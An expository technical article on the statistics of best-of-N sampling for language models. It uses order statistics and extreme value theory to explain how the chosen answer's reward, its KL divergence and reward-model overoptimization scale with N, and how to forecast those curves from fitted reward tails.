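# Predicting how best-of-N sampling scales: order statistics and the tails of reward distributions

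## Best-of-N sampling and the statistics of the largest draw

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt N times, a scoring program rates every answer, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also calls it "rejection sampling" and "reranking". It takes N times the computation of a single answer, plus the scoring. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat services. The method keeps the largest of N random scores, so it can be studied directly with the statistics of sorted samples, an old subject also used in insurance and reliability engineering.

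### One prompt and 64 answers

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that consulted web pages before answering. For a small study in *WebGPT* (2021), researchers sampled 64 of its answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four centred on another named culture (two Croatian, one Indian, one Vietnamese). Eight included a remark that there is no standard wedding. The highest-scoring answer, which best-of-64 returns, was one of those eight, although its remark was only that there is no standard *American* wedding. A reader in Vietnam might well have preferred a different answer.

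The scores came from a reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Its training data are human comparisons. In an example from Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, an annotator sees two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, one citing Rayleigh scattering and the other trailing off into "it's basically just physics", and picks the first. Training then looks for scores r that make such choices probable under the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

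P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change these percentages.

The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, such as the correctness of a solution or the verdict of a judge everyone agrees to trust. Human verdicts are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model as the trusted judge and selected samples with smaller reward models trained on its labels.

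The scaling of best-of-N can refer to any of three curves. The first is the average proxy reward of the chosen answer, which cannot fall as N grows because an extra draw never lowers a maximum. The second is the average true quality of that answer, which can fall. Gao and colleagues found that it rose and then declined while the proxy reward was still climbing. The third is coverage, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct, whether or not the scorer ranks it first. Coverage cannot fall either, and on tasks with right and wrong answers it is an upper limit on average true quality, because a correct answer can be selected only if the model produced one.

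### The largest of N draws

When N scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the kth score is called the kth order statistic, and the last one, the top order statistic, is the maximum. In a table of made-up rewards in Lambert's book, one prompt's four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, so the third order statistic is 0.6 and the top one is 0.8.

Write F(x) for the probability that a single answer scores at most x. The largest of N scores is at most x exactly when every one of them is, and for independent answers the probabilities multiply:

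P(max ≤ x) = F(x)^N

If one answer in a hundred exceeds a score x, so that F(x) = 0.99, the best of 10 answers exceeds x with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The best of 100 exceeds it with probability about 63%.

Reward models use arbitrary units, and it helps to get rid of them. Replace each score by its quantile u = F(score), the share of the model's answers to this prompt that score no higher. If ties never happen, the quantile of a single random answer is uniform between 0 and 1. For the chosen answer the formula above becomes P(U ≤ u) = u^N, and differentiating gives the density

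N u^(N−1)

The quantile of the chosen answer follows the Beta(N,1) distribution for any reward model and any prompt. Its mean is the integral of u · N u^(N−1) from 0 to 1, which equals N/(N+1).

We can find that mean without calculus by drawing one more answer after the choice. All N+1 answers are equally likely to have the highest score, so the new answer outscores the chosen one with probability 1/(N+1), and the chosen answer wins with probability N/(N+1). If ties are possible, N/(N+1) is an upper limit on the win rate, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

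The density quickly concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) state in *Whether or Where?* that half of the selected answers at N = 64 come from above the 99th percentile; the exact share is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. A flaw in the reward model that affects only the top 1% of answers can therefore affect nearly half of what users see, even if it hardly shows in an average over all answers.

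To return to the reward model's own units, let F⁻¹(u) be the score at quantile u. The expected maximum is then a weighted average of the quantile function:

E[max] = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) · N u^(N−1) du

The model and the scorer affect only F⁻¹, and N affects only the weight. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) used this separation to explain an odd result with image generators. Reinforcement learning with FlowGRPO raised the SD3.5-M generator's average score on a hard set of prompts from 0.18 to 0.24, but lowered its best-of-128 score from 0.69 to 0.67. Training had improved the typical image but lowered the top quantiles, which receive almost all the weight at N = 128.

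Two distributions give clean answers. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, then F⁻¹(u) = u and the expected maximum is N/(N+1) again.

If scores are exponential, with P(score > x) = e^−x, then F⁻¹(u) = −ln(1 − u), and the integral works out to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

If N alarm clocks each ring after an independent exponential time with mean 1, the first ring comes after 1/N on average. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the remaining clocks in effect start afresh, and the next ring takes another 1/(N−1) on average. This continues until only one clock is left, which takes 1 on average. The time of the final ring is the maximum of the N draws, and its average is the sum of these waits, which is 2.93 for N = 10, 5.19 for N = 100 and 7.49 for N = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) builds on Alfréd Rényi's result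 that sorted scores from any distribution behave like sorted exponential draws passed through one order-preserving function. The best of N scores therefore behaves like the time of the final ring passed through that function.

The normal distribution has no such simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values. The table below compares them with the other two cases, giving each expected maximum in standard deviations above the mean of its own distribution.

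| N | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 |

In noisy data, one could mistake the three for each other at N = 10 but not at N = 100. They become distinguishable because of the upper tail, whose shape determines which of three limit laws the maximum follows.

### How far the choice moves the output

Always returning the top-scoring answer changes the distribution of answers. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the answers best-of-N chooses, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under best-of-N and its probability under the model alone. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

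The quantile picture gives its value in a few lines. A single answer has density 1 at every quantile and the chosen answer has density N u^(N−1), so the ratio is N u^(N−1) and its logarithm is ln N + (N−1) ln u. It remains to average ln u over chosen answers. Since P(U ≤ u) = u^N, the quantity −ln U is exponential with mean 1/N. Hence

KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model is 1.40 nats at N = 10, 5.91 at N = 1,000 and 10.00 at N = 60,000. Drawing only from the top 1/N of answers would give exactly ln N, which is nearly one nat more, because best-of-N favors high-scoring answers without excluding all the others. The divergence grows so slowly with N that large values are impractical to reach by sampling. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and matching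 that by sampling would take some 60,000 answers per prompt. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

The formula requires that no two samples tie in score, even if they are copies of the same text. Mroueh's condition is that different answers get different scores and that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Language models do not strictly meet this condition, but many papers used the formula as an equality for them until Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. At most, best-of-N returns the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

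The size of the error depends on how often the model gives the same answer more than once. Beirami and colleagues also show that if no single answer has probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. At N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, that is 0.002 nats, which is negligible. A model writing several paragraphs will often meet this condition comfortably, but a model answering a multiple-choice question with one letter will be far from meeting it.

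### Every N from one pool

Drawing new answers for each measurement of these curves is wasteful, because 64 answers yield only one observation of best-of-64, and best-of-32 then needs a new set. *WebGPT* describes a better method, which has since become common. It samples K answers to the prompt once, then scores and stores them as a candidate pool. For any N up to K, it finds the answer with the highest proxy reward in every possible subset of N answers from the pool and averages the results over the subsets.

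Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward, with rank 1 the lowest. The answer at rank i comes out on top of a subset only if the subset contains it and draws its other N−1 members from the i−1 answers below. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the weight of that answer is

w_i = C(i−1, N−1) / C(K, N)

and the estimate is the sum of w_i times whatever one wants to know about answer i, be it proxy reward or true quality. It is unbiased because any N members of the pool are themselves N independent draws from the model. Each subset gives the right result on average, and so does the mean over all of them. The subsets overlap heavily, but overlap affects only the noise.

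Lambert's four scores make a pool with K = 4. Suppose, as an addition to Lambert's example, that the answers scoring 0.5 and 0.6 are correct and the other two are wrong. For N = 2 there are six possible pairs. The highest score is 0.8 in three of them, 0.6 in two and 0.5 in one, so the expected proxy reward is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.5)/6 = 0.683. Five of the six pairs contain a correct answer, so estimated coverage is 0.83.

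| N | Proxy reward of the chosen answer | Chance that the chosen answer is correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Here the proxy reward climbs steadily and coverage reaches certainty while accuracy drops to zero, because the scorer's favourite happens to be wrong.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that the N/(N+1) rule also holds for a finite pool. If the answer at rank k in a pool of K counts as quantile k/(K+1), the chosen answer's average quantile is exactly N/(N+1) for every pool size, and ties can only lower it. In the example, the average rank for N = 2 is (3 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 2)/6 = 10/3, and dividing by 5 gives 2/3. With ties, the number of subsets whose top score equals a given value is C(E, N) − C(L, N), where E answers score at most that value and L score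 strictly less, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) explains.

Drawing from the pool with replacement gives estimates that are too low, since some of the N draws will be repeats. In the small pool, it lowers the estimate at N = 4 from 0.800 to 0.729. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares several estimators of the expected maximum and finds that the subset average is unbiased and two others are biased downward.

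An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. At N = K, there is only one subset, so the estimate depends entirely on the top answer. Estimating beyond K requires an assumption about the tail of the reward distribution.

### Independent draws, one prompt at a time

Both the algebra and the pool method assume that the N answers are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Sampling the same model repeatedly with the same prompt and settings satisfies this assumption, but asking the model to revise its earlier attempts or changing the sampling temperature halfway through violates it.

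They also apply to one prompt at a time, and F is specific to that prompt. This matters for reward models because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change any of the training comparisons. The comparisons therefore don't set a common zero across prompts, and a score of 2.0 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. A benchmark curve is an average of many one-prompt curves, and it can have a shape that none of them has.

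## How fast the highest score grows: the three domains of attraction

When N is large, a shortcut gives the growth rate of the expected maximum without an integral. Among N answers, the average number scoring above x is N(1 − F(x)). The best answer should land roughly where this number has fallen to one. Call that score the one-in-N level, L_N:

1 − F(L_N) = 1/N

Let u_N be the score that a single answer exceeds with probability 1/N, so P(X > u_N) = 1/N, where X is the score of one answer. All N independent answers stay below u_N with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 37% for large N, so the maximum exceeds u_N in about 63% of runs. Finding the growth rate for a given distribution is mostly a matter of solving this equation for u_N.

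Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how the level moves. When ln N rises by a small amount, L_N rises by h(L_N) times that amount, where

h(x) = (1 − F(x)) / f(x)

and f is the density of the scores. At its current rate of decline, the tail probability would take a distance of about h to fall by a factor of e. Doubling N adds 0.69 to ln N, so it raises the level by about 0.69 h(L_N). If h shrinks higher up the tail, each doubling is worth less than the one before it. If h grows, each is worth more.

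### One maximum in three units

The exponential distribution, with its alarm clocks, already contains every limit law in the theory. Let T be the largest of N exponential draws with mean 1. Then

P(T ≤ ln N + x) = (1 − e^−x/N)^N → exp(−e^−x)

because (1 − y/N)^N tends to e^−y. So T equals ln N plus a random amount whose distribution stops changing as N grows. The name for that distribution is the Gumbel law. It has its peak at 0, a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 1.28. At N = 1,000 this gives an expected maximum of 6.91 + 0.58 = 7.49, the same as the exact sum of fractions.

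Suppose we put the exponential scores on a different scale without changing their order. If we replace each score X with e^(X/a), the chance of exceeding v becomes v^−a, which is the Pareto distribution with index a. The best score is then N^(1/a) times a random factor that follows the Fréchet law. If we instead replace X with 1 − e^(−X/c), the scores have a ceiling at 1, and the chance that a score lies within x of it is x^c. The best score then falls short of the ceiling by N^(−1/c) times a random factor, which leads to the Weibull law.

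Both conversions preserve the order of the answers, so best-of-N returns the same answer in all three cases. The curve of proxy reward against N can grow logarithmically, follow a power law or level off at a ceiling, depending only on the scorer's scale. The three domains therefore classify score scales and don't measure the quality of the chosen answer.

### The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem

Most distributions are not disguised exponentials with such a simple conversion, but the same three laws cover a great many of them. Let M_N be the largest of N independent draws from F. Suppose there are scaling constants s_N > 0 and b_N such that the distribution of

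(M_N − b_N) / s_N

converges, as N grows, to some law H that does not put all its probability on one point. Then H is a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull law, up to a change of origin and unit. Fisher and Tippett studied the limiting forms in 1928, and Gnedenko established necessary and sufficient conditions for each of them in 1943, as Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) recount in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*.

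Doubling N shows why there are only three limiting shapes. The best of 2N answers is the better of two independent bests of N, so a limiting distribution must keep its shape when we take the better of two independent draws from it. If H is its distribution function, H squared must equal H after a shift or a stretch. Squaring the Gumbel law shifts it up by ln 2, squaring the Fréchet law stretches it by 2^(1/a), and squaring the Weibull law shrinks the distance to the ceiling by a factor of 2^(1/c). Most of the theorem's proof consists of showing that no other shape works.

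The domain of attraction of a limit law H is the class of distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to H. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a test for membership: N(1 − F(s_N x + b_N)), the average number of answers scoring above the moving threshold s_N x + b_N, must converge to −ln H(x). The conditions can also be stated in terms of the tail alone.

| Domain | Limit law H(x) | Condition on the tail | Examples |
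|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | exp(−x^−a) for x > 0 | P(score > tx) / P(score > t) → x^−a as t grows | Pareto |
| Gumbel | exp(−e^−x) | P(score > t + x·h(t)) / P(score > t) → e^−x as t nears the top of the range | Exponential, Gaussian, lognormal |
| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^c) for x < 0 | P(within tx of the ceiling) / P(within t of it) → x^c as t → 0 | Uniform, beta |

Smooth distributions allow an easier test, of the kind that von Mises introduced in 1936 and Bingham (2020) surveys in *Extremes and regular variation*. If the slope of h approaches a constant γ at the top of the range, the sign of γ determines the domain. The distribution is in the Fréchet domain with a = 1/γ if γ is positive, the Weibull domain with c = −1/γ if γ is negative, and the Gumbel domain if γ is zero. Statisticians call γ the extreme-value index.

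The theorem guarantees less than the central limit theorem, which applies to averages from every distribution with finite variance. Here the existence of a limit is an assumption, and some ordinary-looking distributions fail it. The theorem also doesn't supply s_N and b_N, which are needed to plot best-of-N scores and have to be derived from F. Nor does it give how large N must be for the limit to be a good approximation. Even when the distribution of the maximum converges, its mean may be infinite. For example, a Pareto distribution with index a ≤ 1 satisfies the theorem, but its expected maximum is infinite at every N.

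### Growth rates from the tail

For a standard normal variable the chance of exceeding a large z is about e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives

z²/2 + ln z + ln √(2π) = ln N

The squared term dominates when z is large, so z is roughly √(2 ln N). Gaussian rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ therefore have an expected maximum of about μ + σ√(2 ln N). Here h is close to σ²/(x − μ), which falls as x rises. Gui and colleagues model the score as a 0-or-1 quality plus Gaussian noise, and find that raising the top score by one unit takes roughly e^(L_N/σ²) times as many samples. With σ = 1 and N = 1,000, L_N is 3.09 and this approximation gives a factor of 22. The actual factor for a single Gaussian is 46, because h keeps falling as the top score rises.

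Exponential rewards with mean m have constant h = m, and their expected maximum is about m(ln N + 0.577).

A lognormal reward is e^(σZ) for a standard normal Z. The exponential function preserves order, so the largest of N rewards comes from the largest Z. It grows like exp(σ√(2 ln N)), which is faster than any power of ln N but slower than any positive power of N.

For Pareto rewards with tail x^−a, solving x^−a = 1/N gives L_N = N^(1/a). The integral for the expected maximum can also be solved exactly, and if a > 1, it is approximately Γ(1 − 1/a) · N^(1/a) for large N, where Γ is the gamma function. With a = 2, the average best score is 17.7 at N = 100 and 56 at N = 1,000. Rare, very high scores raise the average well above the median best score, which is only 12 at N = 100.

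For bounded rewards, suppose an answer has probability x^c of scoring within x of the ceiling. The best of N answers then typically scores within N^(−1/c) of the ceiling, and the average gap is Γ(1 + 1/c) N^(−1/c). Reducing N^(−1/c) to 0.01 takes 10,000 answers if c = 2, 100 if c = 1 (the uniform case), and 10 if c = 1/2.

### The same domain, different curves

Gaussian, exponential and lognormal rewards all belong to the Gumbel domain, but their best scores grow at very different rates. At N = 1,000 the expected best score is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for a Gaussian and 6.5 for an exponential. For a lognormal with σ = 1, even the median best score is 10.6 standard deviations above the mean. Membership requires only that the slope of h tend to zero, so h itself can shrink, as it does for the Gaussian, stay constant, as it does for the exponential, or grow almost in proportion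 to x, as it does for the lognormal. The domain therefore determines the shape of the random scatter around L_N but not how fast L_N grows.

The lognormal is especially easy to assign to the wrong domain. Around N = 1,000 with σ = 1, its one-in-N level grows roughly as N^0.30, as it would for a Pareto distribution with index 3.4. The exponent falls as N grows, but so slowly that the change would be hard to detect from a few hundred scores.

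Scores with an upper bound can still belong to the Gumbel domain. One example is Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ passed through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns Bradley–Terry scores into probabilities. The resulting scores all lie below 1, but the gap between the highest of N scores and 1 shrinks like exp(−σ√(2 ln N)), which is slower than any negative power of N.

The three domains match the usual descriptions of tails only roughly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), which applies the theorem to best-of-N, matches light tails with Gumbel, heavy tails with Fréchet and bounded variables with Weibull. This works as a first guide, but the lognormal belongs to the Gumbel domain even though its tail is heavy, meaning that it falls more slowly than every exponential. Some authors also call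 a bounded distribution "heavy-tailed" when many answers crowd just below the ceiling, as with c = 1/2 above, although every bounded distribution is light-tailed in the strict sense. The difference matters when a method such as Best-of-Tails uses more caution for heavy tails, because a score that cannot exceed 1 poses different risks from one that can reach a million.

### Gaussian rewards in numbers

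The formula √(2 ln N) is the one people most often quote, and it is not very accurate. The table sets it beside the exact expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The last column adds the next terms of the expansion:

√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) + 0.577/√(2 ln N)

The first two terms sum to the usual choice of b_N, and the third is the mean of the Gumbel distribution times the scale s_N = 1/√(2 ln N).

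| N | Exact | √(2 ln N) | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.87 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.45 | 6.79 | 6.45 |

The simple formula √(2 ln N) is 39% too high at N = 10 and 11% too high at N = 10,000. It is still 5% too high at ten billion draws, where *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 6.45. The formula leaves out the ln z term in the equation for the level, and that term is slow to become negligible. The error is larger for lognormal rewards because it is in an exponent. With σ = 1 and N = 1,000, exp(√(2 ln N)) is 41, but the median best score is 24.

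Even with the level corrected, the distribution of the maximum approaches the Gumbel shape slowly. Hall proved in 1979 that the largest error in the distribution function shrinks only as 1/ln N, even with the best scaling constants. Halving that error requires doubling ln N, which means squaring N, so two halvings take N from 100 to 10,000 and then to 100 million. With the usual constants, the error shrinks slightly more slowly, as (ln ln N)² / (16e ln N) according to Lei and colleagues.

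The reason is again h, because the Gumbel law would be nearly perfect if h stayed constant over the range where the maximum fluctuates. For exponential scores h is constant, and the error shrinks as 1/N. For Gaussian scores at N = 1,000, h still changes by about a tenth over a typical fluctuation. *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics* (2020) likewise finds that convergence is slowest for distributions far from the exponential, and transforms the variable to make its distribution closer to exponential before applying the limit law. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) shows that convergence can have any rate in any domain, not only the Gumbel, and that a suitable correction can improve the rate from 1/ln N to 1/N.

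For best-of-N, the error can be modest. Yano and colleagues put the average deviation of the Gaussian approximation at 3–4% for N = 32, and their method does not rely on it for smaller samples. If rewards are assumed Gaussian, one can also skip the limit law and multiply the exact tabulated expected maximum of N standard normal draws by σ, as *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) does for the upper tail. Without a table, one can use Chen and Tyler's formula, which approximates this value by the normal quantile at 0.5264^(1/N) and is off by about 0.02 standard deviations on average for N up to 1,000.

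A more troublesome effect of slow growth is that √(ln N) and ln N look alike over any range that people can afford to test. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a straight line in ln N to the exact Gaussian values from N = 2 to 300 and gets

0.659 + 0.396 ln N

with an R² of 0.989. Someone who saw only this fit might conclude that the rewards had an exponential tail. Extended to N = 10,000, the line gives 4.30 instead of 3.85, and at ten billion it gives 9.8 instead of 6.45. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a different variable, the number M of human comparisons used to train the reward model. As M went from 600 to 300,000, a curve in √(ln M) fitted the peak gain in gold reward with an R² of 0.992, and one in ln M with 0.990. The authors had a theoretical reason to prefer the square root, but the fit alone hardly decides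 between them.

### What a doubling buys

Users pay for each sample in best-of-N, so the table shows how much they gain by doubling N. For Gaussian, exponential and Pareto rewards, it gives the change in the expected maximum, and for bounded rewards, the change in the average gap to the ceiling. For lognormal rewards, it gives the change in the geometric mean of the best score. That mean is exactly e raised to the power of σ times the Gaussian expected maximum.

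| Rewards | N from 10 to 20 | 100 to 200 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | +0.33 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | +0.67 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | +39% | +27% | +21% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | +41% | +41% | +41% |
| Uniform (c = 1), gap to ceiling | −48% | −50% | −50% |
| Bounded with c = 2, gap to ceiling | −28% | −29% | −29% |

Between 10 and 20 answers, the lognormal and the Pareto distribution are almost indistinguishable. By 2,000 they have clearly parted.

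The expected gain from each additional answer diminishes for every reward distribution with a finite mean. The (N+1)th draw adds the integral of F(x)^N (1 − F(x)) over all x to the expected maximum, and this can only shrink as N grows, because F is at most 1. With Pareto rewards, every doubling of N multiplies the best score by the same factor, but each doubling requires more new samples than the last, so the gain per sample still falls when the mean is finite.

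The families also differ in how much the best score varies from run to run. For Gaussian rewards, the spread of the best score shrinks as N grows. At N = 1,000 it is about 0.35 times the standard deviation of a single draw, so two runs on the same prompt will usually reach similar best scores. For exponential rewards, the spread stays near 1.28 times the mean of a single draw as N grows. For Pareto rewards, the spread grows along with the best score.

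### Pass/fail, counts and ties

Many scorers return discrete scores. A set of unit tests, for example, may return only pass or fail. If a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and each answer passes with probability p, the best of N scores 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The average gap between the best score and the maximum of 1 is therefore (1 − p)^N. This gap shrinks exponentially with N, faster than in any case so far, and each doubling of N squares it. With p = 0.1, the gap is 0.35 at N = 10, 0.12 at N = 20 and 0.015 at N = 40.

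The theorem doesn't help here, because for large N the maximum is almost always 1, and no rescaling turns that into a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull law. The same is true of any score with a top mark that answers reach with positive probability, such as a grade from 1 to 10. Once N is large enough for several answers to get the top mark, the score can't distinguish between them. At p = 0.1 and N = 40, four answers pass on average, and the tie-breaking rule decides which one the user sees.

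Whole-number scores can lack a limit law even when they have no maximum. Suppose a scorer takes exponential scores with mean 1 and rounds them down. For large N, the highest rounded score is distributed approximately like ln N plus a Gumbel random variable, with the sum rounded down. As N grows, ln N moves from one integer towards the next, and the probabilities of the neighbouring integers shift with it. Each time N grows by a factor of e, the same cycle repeats one integer higher. The probabilities never settle, so there is no limit law.

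*Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (Ottolini, 2020) classifies whole-number scores by the limit of P(score > k+1) / P(score > k) as k grows. If the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, as for the rounded exponential, the maximum spreads over many integers in this cycling pattern. If the limit is 0, as for the Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of rare events, the tail falls faster than geometrically, and for large N the maximum almost always takes one of two adjacent values.

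A scorer that counts an answer's merits might produce approximately Poisson scores. If the mean count is 1, the best of 1,000 answers scores 5 with probability 53% and 6 with probability 37%. At N = 4,000, the probabilities are 62% for 6 and 24% for 7. At N = 10,000, they are 43% for 6 and 47% for 7. Briggs, Song and Prellberg (2009) computed such probabilities for N up to 10^40 in *A note on the distribution of the maximum*, and the probability keeps shifting between neighbouring scores over that whole range.

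They also tested the textbook growth rate for Poisson maxima, ln N / ln ln N, and found it a very poor approximation. It doesn't depend on the mean of the scores, and for a mean of 1 and N = 1,000 it gives 3.6, when the most likely maximum is 5. Their formula, which uses the Lambert W function (the inverse of w·e^w) and one further correction, stays within one unit of the most likely value in every case they plotted.

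When scores follow a Poisson-like distribution, two or more samples usually tie for the highest score. Ottolini proves that the probability of a unique winner keeps oscillating between 0 and 1/e as N grows, so for large N at least 63% of runs end in a tie.

The exact formula for the maximum and the candidate-pool calculation both still work. With Poisson scores of mean 1, the expected maximum rises smoothly, from 4.23 at N = 100 to 5.51 at N = 1,000 and 6.67 at N = 10,000. But none of the three universal shapes can replace F.

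### Tails that appear late

Mixtures are harder to guard against, because extrapolating from small N can fail even when the theorem holds. Suppose that 999 answers in 1,000 have standard normal scores, and the remaining one has a feature that the reward model overrates, so its score is normal with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The expected best scores at N = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 1.58, 2.84, 5.2 and 7.5, compared with 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85 without the rare answers. The curve follows the Gaussian prediction at first, then bends sharply upward around N = 1,000, where the first overrated answer typically appears.

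For this mixture, the ratio of the expected maximum to √(2 ln N) tends to 1, so formally the maximum still grows like √(2 ln N), as it does in the two-Gaussian model of Gui and colleagues. But the extra 6 points remain as N grows, and they become small in comparison only when √(2 ln N) is much larger than 6, which means N far beyond 60 million.

Faria and Smith (2025) handle this situation in *Sample, Don't Search* by replacing N with wN, the number of draws from the dominant component, where w is that component's weight. They report that reward scores on their tasks look like Gaussian mixtures. For the rare component above, wN is 1 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 10,000. The expected maximum of ten standard Gaussian draws is 1.54, and adding this to the component's mean of 6 recovers 7.5.

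A rare component can even change the domain. If one answer in 1,000 has a Pareto score with index 2 and the rest are standard normal, the mixture belongs to the Fréchet domain, however small the Pareto share. But the Pareto part's one-in-N level doesn't reach the Gaussian part's until N ≈ 14,000. At a million answers, the levels are 32 for the Pareto part and 4.8 for the Gaussian part. A pool of 200 candidate answers has an 82% chance of containing no Pareto scores, in which case a curve computed from it would look Gaussian throughout.

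## Estimating the tail and extrapolating the score curve

Someone who has scored 100 answers to a prompt may want to predict how much generating another 900 would raise the best score. The increase depends mostly on scores near or above the highest of the first 100, so any forecast needs a guess about the shape of the upper tail.

### Fitting a Gaussian to the top scores

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou make this guess by assuming that scores above some threshold follow the upper end of a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Below the threshold, their distribution can have any shape. The fitted normal curve describes only the scores above the threshold, so μ need not be close to the average score.

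Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Score m answers and keep the top 10% of the scores.
2. Compute the mean M and the standard deviation S of the scores kept.
3. Set σ̂ = S / 0.411 and μ̂ = M − 1.755 σ̂.
4. Forecast the best of N as μ̂ + σ̂ E(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

The two constants come from the standard normal distribution, whose top 10% begins at z = 1.282. Draws above that point have mean λ = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) = 1.755, where φ is the normal density and Φ its distribution function. Their variance is 1 + zλ − λ² = 0.169, so their standard deviation is 0.411. For a normal distribution with parameters μ and σ, the top 10% therefore has mean μ + 1.755σ and standard deviation 0.411σ, and step 3 solves these two equations. The assumption covers the top 20% of scores, but the algorithm uses only the top 10% to avoid irregularities near the boundary.

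Suppose m = 100 and the ten highest scores are 2.3, 2.4, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3 and 4.0. Their mean is 2.80 and their standard deviation is 0.494, so σ̂ = 1.20 and μ̂ = 0.69. Since E(1,000) = 3.24, the forecast for best-of-1,000 is 0.69 + 1.20 × 3.24, or about 4.6.

If the top score had been 3.5 instead of 4.0, the forecast would have been 4.1. Changing one score out of a hundred moves the forecast by almost half a point, about the same as the gain from increasing the number of answers from 1,000 to 4,000.

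Li and colleagues prove that, at any fixed level of confidence, the error of the forecast is at most a constant times

√(ln N / m) + 0.9^N

The second term is the probability that none of the N answers lands in the top 10%, and it is negligible once N reaches 100. The first term comes from the errors in μ̂ and σ̂, which are both of order 1/√m. Step 4 multiplies the error in σ̂ by E(N), which is roughly √(2 ln N), so the number of scores only has to double to hold the error steady as N goes from a thousand to a million.

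The constant matters, even though this seems to require very few samples. If the scores are Gaussian and m = 100, the standard error of the forecast for N = 1,000 is a little over half of σ, while the gain from N = 100 to N = 1,000 is only 0.73σ. With m = 1,000, the standard error falls to about 0.19σ, which is roughly the gain from doubling N once. These figures hold only if the scores stay Gaussian as far into the tail as the forecast extends.

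### Evidence from real reward models

To check the shape, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete two partial solutions to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 5,000 times each, and scored the completions with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They then drew Q–Q plots, which compare the sorted scores with the values expected under a candidate distribution and give a straight line when the two match. The R² values for the two partial solutions were 0.985 and 0.971 with a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, and 0.996 and 0.999 with a truncated normal fitted to the top 20%.

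Points sorted in this way always lie fairly close to a line, so an R² near 1 is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems. Even a perfectly exponential tail plotted against the same truncated normal would reach about 0.98 in a large sample. The two fits exceed that, which favours a Gaussian tail over an exponential one in these two examples. Histograms for nine more partial solutions look similar, with lumpy, skewed bodies and smooth tails. But 5,000 scores provide little information about scores rarer than one in 5,000, and all eleven cases come from one small language model and one reward model.

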